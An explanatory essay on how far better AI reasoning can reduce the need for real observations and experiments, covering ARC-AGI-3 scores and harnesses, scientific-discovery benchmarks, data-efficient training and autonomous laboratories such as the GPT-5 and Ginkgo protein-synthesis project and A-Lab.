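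The top score rises very slowly as the number of candidates grows. Going from 1,000 candidates to 10,000 raises it only from 3.2 standard deviations above the mean to 3.9. Much of any extreme score also comes from the proxy's errors, so a larger search finds more candidates that merely look good. A better proxy improves the whole ranking.

Abundant computation mainly gives an agent more candidates. To improve the proxy, the agent usually has to compare it with real outcomes. Telling whether a proxy's correlation with those outcomes is 0.6 or 0.5 takes about 380 candidates with known outcomes, at the usual statistical error rates, which is a lot when each outcome is a clinical result. A very good reasoner might instead see from the mechanism of a disease why one proxy should be better than another, and this could help more than a much larger laboratory.

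A proxy also becomes less useful as the agent uses it to narrow the candidates. If its correlation with quality is 0.6 across all candidates, the correlation is only about 0.29 among the top-scoring tenth, because their scores vary much less. The robot simulator failed similarly once only the easy positions remained. To choose among good candidates, the agent therefore needs a different, finer test from the one it used to find them.

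### A game, robots and proteins

The best-known case of learning without real trials is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017. It started with only the rules of chess and reached a superhuman level within a day by playing against itself. Its training took about 44 million games, which would have lasted about 5,000 years if played one after another at an hour each. The simulator was perfect because the rules of chess fully determine the result of every move. Solving chess exactly is infeasible, but AlphaZero only needed an approximation good enough to beat its opponents, and it could check every improvement by playing more games.

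No robot simulator is perfect. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's Cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of simulated practice. Engineers randomly varied friction, sizes and other properties so that the hand would learn to handle a range of conditions, which they hoped included the real ones. The real hand succeeded with only about 20% of the hardest scrambles. In 2023 researchers at the University of Zurich trained a racing drone called Swift in simulation, but also used recordings of real flights to correct the simulator. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The two tasks are too different to compare directly, but Swift shows that a modest amount of real data can make a simulator much more useful.

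AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids without simulating how it folds. The 2020 version learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling since 1971. It also compared related sequences from many species, so it could draw on the results of evolution.

Some of titotal's readers saw AlphaFold as a counterexample to the argument about band gaps. The physics of protein folding is also far too complicated to calculate exactly, and human approximations had been poor, yet a neural network suddenly did far better. titotal replied that problems in different fields needn't be equally hard, and that AlphaFold's accuracy was nearer 90% than 99.9%. The readers were right that experts can badly underestimate how well a problem can be approximated. But AlphaFold learned its approximation from half a century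 of measurements, so it is poor evidence that an agent could have found one without them.

If one laboratory needed a week to measure each structure, it would need about 3,300 years to build an archive of 170,000. A thousand laboratories could finish in a little over three years, because no measurement depends on the result of another. An agent with the equipment could therefore build such an archive fairly quickly in a field where measurements are short and independent.

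Most of the archive used to train Skala came from computation, because slow but accurate methods exist for small molecules and the network could apply what it learned to larger ones. An agent with enough computing power could extend that archive without a laboratory, but only to molecules of a size and kind that the slow methods can handle.

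## Tests of how efficiently AI systems explore and learn

Researchers can measure how efficiently an AI system learns by hiding a rule from it and counting the actions or examples it needs to find the rule. These tests use existing systems and mostly small, artificial problems, but they give the most direct evidence of how far better reasoning can replace observation.

### Games without instructions

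ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The player has to work this out by trying things, then apply it to a series of harder levels.

The designers left out letters, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". They assumed only what psychologists call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects pursue goals. Levels must be hard enough that random play solves them less than once in 10,000 attempts, though the designers allow some luck on the first level.

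*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, scores each level by comparing the AI's actions with those of people who were also seeing the game for the first time:

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the number of actions the AI used and h is the human baseline. To set the baseline, the foundation ranked the people who finished the level by how few actions they used and took the upper-median player, for example the third of five. An AI that needs 20 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 25%, and one that needs 50 scores 4%. An unfinished level scores nothing. The formula as printed in the paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text puts the maximum at 115%, and so does *VISTA* (2026), a later study that uses the same measure.

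Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. The game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an AI that completes the first four levels but fails the fifth gets at most 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

The benchmark counts only actions that affect the game, so the AI can reason for as long as it likes between moves without penalty. The score therefore measures how far a system can use reasoning to reduce the observations it needs, though it doesn't separate actions used to find the rules from those used to carry out a plan.

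ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it if at least two of them finished every level, so the 100% figure doesn't describe the average tester. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that testers averaged 48% on the 25 public games.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The best model at the release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize uses to test commercial models (figure from the paper's April revision). A model that finished only the first level of a five-level game at the human pace would score 6.7% for that game. It would average 0.5% if it did this in about one game in 13 and finished no levels in the others.

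In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the previous record was 7.8%, and Opus 5 solved five games that no model had solved before, four of them at or above the human level. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. A harness is the software that shows the model each frame and passes its moves back to the game.

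Scores have risen further since then. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 100.00% for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, but doesn't state the harness. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports much lower scores for the newest models on the Standard harness, with Fable 5.2 in the lead. That news article is the only source for the later Standard scores, whereas ARC Prize published the September figures itself.

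| Model | Date of result, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | not stated |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

### What the harness changes

The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface. After each move, the model keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible reply and loses the private reasoning that led to them. The Provider Adapter harness preserves that reasoning between moves. When the record grows too long, the harness replaces it with a summary, a step called compaction.

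OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why this matters so much. In the official harness that July, GPT-5.6 Sol had to interpret the game again at every move. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found an even larger percentage-point difference in its own tests of Astra.

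The results in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also suggest that Astra was limited more by memory than by reasoning. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to "none", but only 62.7% in a more expensive run with the Standard harness and maximum effort.

ARC Prize reports both figures because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under equal conditions, and the foundation thinks a future general intelligence should be able to succeed with it. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because human players keep their thoughts from one move to the next and can remember at move 50 why they made move 10.

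Low scores can also have other causes. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes five games that imitate the logic of public ARC-AGI-3 games but use short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the semi-private games at the release, needed 29 steps per level on these, compared with 47 for humans. The five games are a small sample and only rough copies, but the model was evidently much better at exploring than its original score suggested.

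The foundation had argued in March that perception wasn't the obstacle. It cited a variant of one game in which Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when researchers at Duke University gave the model a harness that let it search its own history with code. In another game, the same model scored 0% with and without that harness. The first result shows that a model could read the frames of at least one game well enough to win, but not that reading them was easy in the others.

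### Half as many actions

With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI to remain less efficient than humans, even on games that both could solve.

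An AI that halves the number of actions may reduce exploration by much more than half. Suppose that someone who already knows the rules of a level needs 20 actions to finish it, and that a human newcomer needs 50. The newcomer has used 30 actions to learn. An AI that finishes in 24 has used only 4, or 87% fewer. If someone who knows the rules needs only 5 actions, the newcomer has used 45 to learn and the AI 19, or 58% fewer. Astra's average isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

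Astra seems to have needed fewer actions partly because it modelled the game explicitly. It kept notes in its own compact notation, recording where objects were, what each control did and the order of planned moves. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote simulators for individual games. For one maze with moving guards, it wrote programs for navigation, combat and patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. It could then test plans in the simulator without using any actions in the game.

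*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study in which players described their thoughts aloud, finds that people playing the games explore without a concrete hypothesis more often than AI agents do, although both commonly test hypotheses. This kind of exploration uses up actions, but it may also reveal possibilities that the player hadn't thought of.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 in computation, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game, plus $5 for each one they solved. Spending $340 to save a few dozen mouse clicks makes no sense in itself, but it would be well worth the money if each action were a month-long experiment.

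It is much less clear that the same thinking would save months of experiments. The games are deterministic, so one observation of an effect is enough, whereas a noisy experiment needs repetition. The games also respond at once and let players undo moves or restart a level. Their designers made sure a person could work out the rules within about 20 minutes, using ideas people already have. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

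The score also can't distinguish a strongly superhuman player from a slightly superhuman one. Because of the cap, an AI that uses 7% fewer actions than the baseline gets about the same score as one that uses 90% fewer. Only the raw action counts can show the difference, and those can't fall below the length of the shortest solution.

Training on similar games can also affect how efficiently a model explores in these tests. The foundation suspects that developers did this with its two earlier benchmarks, deliberately or not. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think matched the puzzles' code numbers to the correct colours, although the prompt never mentioned this coding. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 are deliberately different from the public ones, but a developer can generate millions of other games to train a model on. A model trained this way would explore a new game efficiently because it had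 already made most of its mistakes in training.

### Choosing an informative experiment

In a game, a lucky move can look like a well-chosen one. *BoxingGym* (2025) tests more directly how well an AI chooses experiments, using ten simulated scientific settings. In one, the AI chooses which sums and delays to offer people in order to learn how they weigh money now against money later. Each setting is a probabilistic model, so the researchers can calculate the expected information gain of any experiment the AI proposes.

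*Model Discovery Agent* (2026) tests a newer system on seven of the settings and describes the three scores. The first measures how well the AI predicts new results after up to ten experiments. The second, a regret, compares the expected information gain of the AI's experiments with that of the best of 100 random ones. For the third, the AI explains its findings to a novice model that has run no experiments, and the novice then makes predictions.

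In the earlier example of vibrating devices, if the best random design heated a device to four standard deviations above the average temperature and the AI heated it to two, the AI's regret would be 0.56 − 0.19 = 0.37 bits.

*BoxingGym* found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, struggled both to choose experiments and to explain the results. Letting it build explicit statistical models didn't reliably help. We can infer little from this about current systems, let alone superhuman ones. Measuring regret against 100 random designs is also a lenient test when many experiments are possible, because the best design may be far better than any of the hundred.

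A language model can have the relevant knowledge and still ask poor questions. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) adds a procedure for choosing what to ask. The model lists answers that fit all the replies so far and proposes several questions. For each question, it estimates the probability of a "yes" if each listed answer were correct. The procedure then picks the question with the highest expected information gain.

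In a game of Twenty Questions, the procedure favours "Does it have fur?" if half of the remaining animals have fur. It avoids "Would most people like it?" if a "yes" is equally likely for every animal, because the answer wouldn't help identify the animal.

Choudhury and colleagues found that the procedure did substantially better than asking the same model directly, both in Twenty Questions and in working out a user's preferences. The improvement came entirely from better use of what the model already knew. However, the procedure can find the right answer only if the model can think of it, and a language model supplied the replies in the tests.

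### Rediscovering altered laws

*NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI can work out physical laws from simulated experiments. Each of its 324 tasks, drawn from 12 areas of physics, uses an altered version of a real law, so a model can't just recall the answer from a textbook, as it could with Newton's law of gravity. The AI chooses the inputs of an experiment, sees the results and has to state the formula. In the easier tasks it can measure the relevant quantity directly, and in the harder ones the law is hidden inside a larger system.

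If gravity weakened with the distance to the power of 1.5 instead of 2, doubling the distance would divide the force by 2.8 instead of 4, so two exact measurements would reveal the change. If each measurement had a random error of 5%, two readings at distances of 1 and 2 would give the exponent to within about 0.10, while two at distances of 1 and 100 would give it to within about 0.015. The wider spacing makes the estimate nearly seven times as precise with the same instrument and the same number of readings.

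Zheng and colleagues tested 11 language models. The best could discover laws, but their success fell steeply as the systems became more complex, and even small amounts of noise reduced it a lot. Surprisingly, giving the models a tool for running code sometimes made the more capable ones worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a formula that fitted the data they had.

These were models available in 2025, and the scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how quickly such results can go out of date. The sensitivity to noise is still worth taking seriously, because ARC-AGI-3 has no noise and so doesn't test for it. *NewtonBench* will also remain limited however good the models become, because every hidden law is a variation on a known one and uses variables that are already defined. A perfect score would show that an AI can find the right formula for given quantities, which is a smaller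 achievement than realising that a quantity such as energy is worth defining.

### What a child hears

Models that explore efficiently first have to learn from far more language than a child hears. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of BabyLM, a yearly contest to train language models on as much text as a child might encounter. Most leading companies no longer publish the size of their training data, but Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for its Qwen3 models in 2025. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, that is about 280,000 times what the child hears.

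The comparison exaggerates the difference in efficiency. Qwen3 learned over a hundred languages, programming and much science, which no 13-year-old has. Children also see, touch and ask questions, and they inherit a brain that evolution has shaped. But the genome limits how much information they can inherit. Its roughly three billion letters could hold at most 775 megabytes, about as much as 100 million words of plain text.

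The BabyLM contest tests how much of the gap better training can close by limiting entrants to 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best entries in the first contest did better on its tests than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to imitate childhood by training on simple texts before harder ones, but this mostly failed. The winners improved the design of the network instead.

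*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reported that the best approach combined training to predict the next word with training to fill in missing words. It also reported a strong relationship between the amount of computation and the average score. Computation can evidently make up for some missing data, partly by letting a model go through the same text many times. The 2025 rules limited entrants to ten passes through the text, which is closer to a child's experience.

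The BabyLM contest mainly tests grammar and basic comprehension. Its results suggest that models can learn these from far less text than companies use. But no BabyLM model can discuss medicine or write a long program, and better training can't supply facts that the text leaves out.

### Fixed data, unlimited computation

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how computation can be exchanged for data. They asked how well a language model could do with only 200 million tokens of training text and unlimited computation. The obvious methods, using a larger network and repeating the text more often, both eventually fail because the network starts to memorise the text instead of learning patterns that carry over to new text.

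The team found two remedies. One was much stronger weight decay, which continually pulls the network's internal numbers towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best setting was about 30 times the usual one. With it, the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts new text, fell steadily as the network grew:

loss = E + A / N^α

where N is the number of parameters, and E, A and α come from fitting the curve to the results. E is the loss that an infinitely large network would reach.

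The other remedy was to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Each network picks up different accidental features of the text, and averaging cancels some of these out. This lowered the limit further than enlarging a single network could. With both remedies, the limit for 200 million tokens matched the loss that the ordinary method would reach with 5.17 times as much data, or about a billion tokens.

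Kim and colleagues trained a single network to imitate a group of networks eight times its size in total, and it kept 83% of the benefit of averaging. In a separate experiment, they continued training an existing model on mathematical text, and their methods cut the data needed by a factor of 17.5.

Q Labs runs an open contest called NanoGPT Slowrun (2026), in which entrants train on 100 million tokens with as much computation as they like. Within weeks, Q Labs reported that a group of large networks had matched an ordinary model trained on ten times as much data, a billion tokens.

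A factor of five or ten is valuable, but it is tiny compared with 280,000. The factor of 5.17 is extrapolated to infinite computation from experiments that used about a hundred-thousandth of the data behind a frontier model. Kim and colleagues predict from their scaling curves that the saving persists with more data, but nobody has tested this at the frontier. The methods are simple adjustments that people found in a short time, so a superhuman researcher might find much better ones. Some forecasters expect AI systems to invent far more efficient learners.

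### A prior made of synthetic tables

In some fields, an AI can prepare for small datasets by training on synthetic ones. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) did this for tables, such as a hospital's patient records, in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*. They trained their network, TabPFN, on more than a hundred million synthetic tables and no real ones.

To make each table, a program generated a random network of causes and effects, drew values from it and recorded some of them as columns. TabPFN saw most of the rows in full and had to predict a missing column in the rest. After enough practice, a network that does this well approximates the ideal Bayesian prediction

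p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, φ) × p(φ | D)

where D is the table, x is a new row, y is the missing value, and φ is one of the mechanisms that could have produced the data. The sum covers every mechanism that the program can generate, weighted by how well it explains the table. Calculating this directly would be hopeless, but the trained network produces an approximation in a single step.

TabPFN predicted more accurately than any earlier method on tables with up to 10,000 rows. In 2.8 seconds, it beat a combination of the strongest alternatives that had been tuned for four hours. It matched the accuracy of the best earlier method with about half the data.

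This is a rare case in which computation alone produced a prior that saves real observations. It works because the designers had a good general idea of how tables arise, from a few causes, mostly simple relationships and some noise. The network has no information about a specific disease beyond what the table contains, and its training may lead to wrong predictions if the true mechanism is unlike anything the program generates. The result also covers only tables that have already been collected. An agent that needs 500 patients instead of 1,000 still has to find those 500 and wait for their outcomes.

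### Predicting orbits without finding the law

A model can make excellent predictions without discovering the law behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on simulated paths of planets that obeyed Newton's laws exactly. The network learned to predict the planets' future positions very accurately, but it did not discover the law behind their motion.

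The team then tested whether the network had learned anything like gravity by training it briefly on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. A network that had organised its knowledge around Newton's law should have needed very few examples, but its predictions were poor. When the team used software to find the formula that best fitted them, the result was nonsense, and it differed for each sample of solar systems. The same software recovered Newton's law from the predictions of a simple method given the planets' true masses and positions.

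Some of the difficulty may lie in the data. A planet's acceleration towards a much heavier sun is GM/r², where M is the sun's mass and r is the distance between them. This doesn't depend on the planet's mass, so a light planet and a heavy one on the same orbit move almost identically. A learner that sees only positions can therefore hardly work out the force, which is the acceleration multiplied by the planet's mass. But it could infer from the positions that acceleration falls with the square of the distance, and the formulas didn't contain that either.

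The network only had to continue paths, which doesn't require finding a force. Astronomers predicted paths well for centuries using circles moving on circles. Newton's law is much more useful than a good description of orbits for predicting other things, such as the tides or the path of a rocket. So an agent that intends to act in new circumstances can't rely on having made accurate predictions in familiar ones.

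The study doesn't show that AI systems in general fail to find laws. Unlike Astra in its games, the network couldn't experiment, write down hypotheses or check them. Vafa and colleagues also gave examples of the forces to three reasoning models from 2025. Those models failed to find the law too, but much stronger ones have appeared since.

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) had already succeeded with real data in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*. They trained a network on 30 years of the movements of the sun, planets and large moons, without supplying their masses, and then used similar formula-finding software to recover Newton's law of gravity from it. But they had built in the assumptions that the laws of physics are the same everywhere and in every direction, that force equals mass times acceleration, and that every force has an equal and opposite one. The last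 two are Newton's second and third laws of motion, so the system didn't find the law of gravity from observations alone.

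## Experiments run by AI in automated laboratories

In the tests so far, an experiment was a keypress or a simulation that gave results almost immediately. Experiments with real materials take longer and go wrong in more ways. Autonomous labs, in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out with limited human handling, show how AI systems deal with these delays and failures.

The software and the machines work in rounds. In each round, the software designs a set of experiments, and a checking program rejects any that the equipment can't perform. Robots mix, heat or incubate the samples, and instruments measure them. The software then analyses the measurements and designs the next set. People still prepare and load the materials, and they usually write the robots' instructions.

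### GPT-5 designs recipes for making protein

In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced the results of six months of work with such a loop, which connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robotic laboratory in Boston. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the work in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. GPT-5's task was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without growing living cells. The method mixes lysate, the contents of broken-open bacteria, with salts, sugars, DNA that encodes the protein, and other ingredients. The test protein glows green, so an instrument can measure the yield from the sample's brightness.

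GPT-5 designed its experiments for plates with 384 wells. Each plate had room for four copies each of 78 recipes, plus controls and samples with known amounts of the protein. The robots put 20 microlitres of mixture in each well and usually incubated the plates for 20 hours before measuring them. The team called the six rounds of experiments Steps 0 to 5.

| Step | Plates | Recipes | What was new |
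|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without any examples or results |
| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Internet access, a computer, a rival team's preprint, more detailed data, a new DNA template and better lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | No major change |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A new way of scoring GPT-5's designs |

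The best recipe produced the protein for $422 a gram. The previous record was $698, from the rival preprint that Olsen and colleagues posted in August 2025. Only two of GPT-5's 480 plates had fundamental design flaws. In one of them, GPT-5 got a unit conversion wrong and filled the wells with only glucose and ribose.

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports a total of more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues give 29,527 recipes on 480 plates in their results but use the larger figures in their discussion. Neither document explains the difference. The larger total probably includes about 100 plates that they didn't count towards the six steps. Those plates would have held about 65 recipes each, close to the average of 62 on the other 480. The six steps also sum to only 28,008 recipes, rather than 29,527. Repeated recipes can't explain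 that gap, because counting each recipe only once would lower the sum further. These discrepancies don't affect the $422 figure, which comes from retests of a few finalists.

### What lowered the cost

The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. Olsen's mixture cost $1,676 a litre and yielded about 2.4 grams. GPT-5's best recipe yielded 3.04 grams, so at $422 a gram it cost about $1,283 a litre. The cost per litre fell by 23% and the yield rose by 27%.

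Most of the saving per litre seems to have come from reductions in lysate and DNA that GPT-5 didn't choose. These two ingredients accounted for more than 90% of the cost of Olsen's mixture. The finalists contained 25% lysate instead of 30%, and 5 units of DNA instead of 8.7. According to the paper's description of its methods, these lower amounts were standard, and the robots added the same volume of each ingredient to every well. The other ingredients, which GPT-5 did vary, account for only about $65 of the $393 saved per litre.

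GPT-5 probably deserves more credit for the yield, since its recipes made more protein from less lysate. But Ginkgo's staff had also improved the lysate and switched to a DNA template modelled on Olsen's, just before performance jumped in Step 3. In the same step, GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis software and the preprint with the recipe it had to beat. Because these changes came together, we can't tell how much each contributed. OpenAI's summary of the result mentions the computer, the browser and the papers, but not the new template or lysate. Rerunning the best recipes from Step 2 with the new materials would have helped separate the causes, but Smith and colleagues report no such test.

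There is some evidence that GPT-5's own knowledge helped. Before it saw the preprint, it had suggested several ingredients critical to Olsen's savings, including ribose and potassium phosphate. Several of its more than 20 suggestions ended up in the best recipes.

The study did not compare GPT-5 with a human team or a standard optimisation program designing plates for the same robots, and the team took Olsen's results from the publication instead of making Olsen's mixture again. The team could easily have made a fair comparison, for example by giving GPT-5 half of the 78 places on each plate and an ordinary optimiser the other half. The study shows that a language model can improve a recipe by running a laboratory, but not that it needs fewer experiments than a chemist would.

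The small wells were also only a proxy for the team's reported result. The $422 figure comes from 2-millilitre tubes, where the mixture gets more oxygen. The winning recipe yielded 3.04 grams per litre in tubes but only 0.29 in the 384-well plates, and the finalist that did best in the plates came fifth out of six in tubes. With so few finalists and large measurement errors, the difference in ranking could be partly chance, but it fits the earlier result that a proxy becomes less useful once it has narrowed the candidates.

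The savings may not carry over to other proteins either. When the team used one of the finalists to make 12 other proteins, only six had yields high enough to detect in a standard laboratory test.

### Where the six months went

Six 20-hour incubations take five days in total, less than 3% of the six months. If all the plates in a step had run at once and nothing else had taken any time, the project would have finished about 36 times faster.

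Smith and colleagues describe a lot of manual work, though they don't say how long each part of the project took. At first, the yields of identical mixtures on the same plate could vary by more than 40%. The staff diluted some ingredients so that the robots could measure them accurately, and changed others that were coming out of solution. These changes reduced the typical variation to 17%. Because the number of replicates needed for a given precision grows with the square of the variation, one replicate was then as informative as more than five of the noisiest earlier ones. The staff also bought the ingredients that GPT-5 suggested, prepared new lysate and tested the finalists in tubes by hand.

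The last three steps took two months, so the first three must have taken about four months. Even in the last two months, the laboratory completed only about four plates a day on average. Other projects shared the equipment, and at busy times plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours.

Most of the delay therefore wasn't biological latency, and more staff, more machines or better preparation could have reduced it. A better reasoner might have foreseen some of the problems with the ingredients. But designing the plates faster would have saved little time unless GPT-5's designs were delaying the laboratory's work, and nothing in the paper suggests that they were.

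CABBI (2025), a US bioenergy research centre, describes a smaller, faster project in which an autonomous system improved two enzymes in four rounds over four weeks. The system made and tested fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme, and one of the enzymes became 26 times as active. The tasks are too different to compare the projects directly, but some biological work can evidently be done at a week per round.

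### How many experiments an optimiser saves

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed studies that did compare methods of choosing experiments. One of their measures is

acceleration factor = experiments the reference method needs / experiments the guided method needs

where both methods have to reach the same level of performance. If random trials need 60 experiments to find a good enough material and a guided method needs 10, the acceleration factor is 6.

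Most of the guided methods used Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The program then picks experiments that look promising or whose results are hard to predict.

The median acceleration factor across the studies was 6, ranging from 1.3 to 100. Adesiji and colleagues report that the factor tends to increase with the number of variables. Suppose a good result requires every variable to be within a particular 30% of its range. About one random trial in 37 succeeds with three variables, and about one in 1,370 with six. A guided method can learn from near misses, so its advantage over random trials should grow as variables are added.

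The 33 values that Adesiji and colleagues list follow this pattern only roughly.

| Number of variables | Values listed | Median acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 7 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 13 | 10 |
| 5 to 10 | 13 | 7.4 |

A factor of 6 probably overstates the advantage over a competent scientist, because most of the studies used random trials as the baseline. In one simulated task where only temperature varied, experts needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best setting and the optimiser needed 10, a factor of about 1.3.

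Another study compared an optimiser with 50 expert chemists on a reaction with ten variables. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the optimiser had overtaken their average. Within 50 experiments it found the best conditions in the dataset, which none of the chemists found. An agent with the chemists' better prior and the optimiser's better use of results should outperform both.

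The factor also depends on what level of performance counts as success. In one study of the toughness of printed structures, it was 18 for one level and 56 for another. Adesiji and colleagues examined 111 papers on autonomous labs and found that only about 40% included any benchmark, so disappointing results may be missing.

An acceleration factor compares the number of experiments needed, rather than the time they take. Sixty random experiments of 20 hours each can all run at once and finish in 20 hours, while ten guided ones take more than eight days if each depends on the previous result.

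The benefit of choosing experiments well also fades as the number of experiments grows, because random trials eventually cover the possibilities too. In the studies that Adesiji and colleagues reviewed, the guided method's lead in performance was largest after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. The six finalists in the GPT-5 study used 22 ingredients that GPT-5 could vary, which would put the peak at 220 to 440 recipes. This estimate is rough, because the review's acceleration factors come from problems with at most ten variables. But it suggests that an ordinary optimiser might have done well with a small fraction of the roughly 30,000 recipes that GPT-5 tested.

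A 2026 study compared AI designs with those of human experts. Anthropic had two of its Claude models design binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. Adaptyv, whose automated laboratory tested the designs, reports that the models matched or exceeded human experts on many of the tasks. This is better evidence about skill than a comparison with a published record, although both companies have an interest in a good result. The comparison covers the quality of the designs, not how many experiments or weeks a project needs.

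### When software misreads the results

Results in the GPT-5 study were easy to interpret because the wells glowed in proportion to the amount of protein, but other measurements leave more room for error. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes A-Lab, an autonomous lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California that makes inorganic powders. Robots mixed and heated ingredients, then took X-ray diffraction patterns of the products. Software used these patterns, which depend on how the atoms are arranged, to decide whether A-Lab had made the intended compound. Chemistry World reported the claim that A-Lab made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 it attempted.

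*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, by Leeman, Liu and colleagues, used A-Lab as an example of the pitfalls in such work and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. One difficulty is that a mixture of two known compounds can produce a pattern that looks like that of a new compound. Another is that two elements may randomly share the same positions in a crystal, in which case a supposedly new compound can turn out to be a known one. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, defended the work but conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better.

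The A-Lab team published a correction in January 2026, according to Helix (2026), a science magazine at Northwestern University. According to Briefly's summary, *Author Correction*, the team checked the patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. The team also explained that "novel" meant new to A-Lab's prediction software, not necessarily new to science. The correction therefore supports A-Lab's ability to make most of its targets, but the team no longer claims that the materials were new to science, which had attracted the most attention.

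Running more experiments can't fix a mistake like this. Suppose that 5% of attempts produce a new compound and the software recognises all of them, but also reports a new compound in 10% of the other attempts. About two thirds of the reported discoveries are then false, whether the laboratory makes a hundred attempts or a million. An autonomous lab may also make things worse by moving on to the next target as soon as its software reports a success.

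AI systems have become better at some kinds of analysis since then. In two examples from Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude Opus 5 received a two-sentence prompt and a contract laboratory's raw files from two common chemical measurements. It finished the analyses in 23 and 19 minutes, and its results matched the laboratory's, with a purity of 96.4% compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. These were routine analyses, so they don't show how well Claude would recognise a crystal that nobody has seen before.

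### An enzyme system in old data

Some discoveries can begin without a laboratory. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) presented an early result from the company's new biology laboratory. Scientists first noticed CRISPR, a bacterial defence system they later turned into a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. Anthropic wanted to know whether AI agents could find similar oddities in the huge DNA databases that biologists have already collected.

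According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours and found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked 20 for closer study. Anthropic estimates that this work would have taken an expert weeks or months. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a series of repeats next to two genes, one for a reverse transcriptase and the other for a protein with no known function. Anthropic named the system ART.

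Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* distinguishes what came from old data from what came from new experiments.

| Finding | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| The repeats lie next to the two genes | Existing DNA databases |
| The repeats produce many small RNA molecules during an infection | Data from an experiment published in 2022 |
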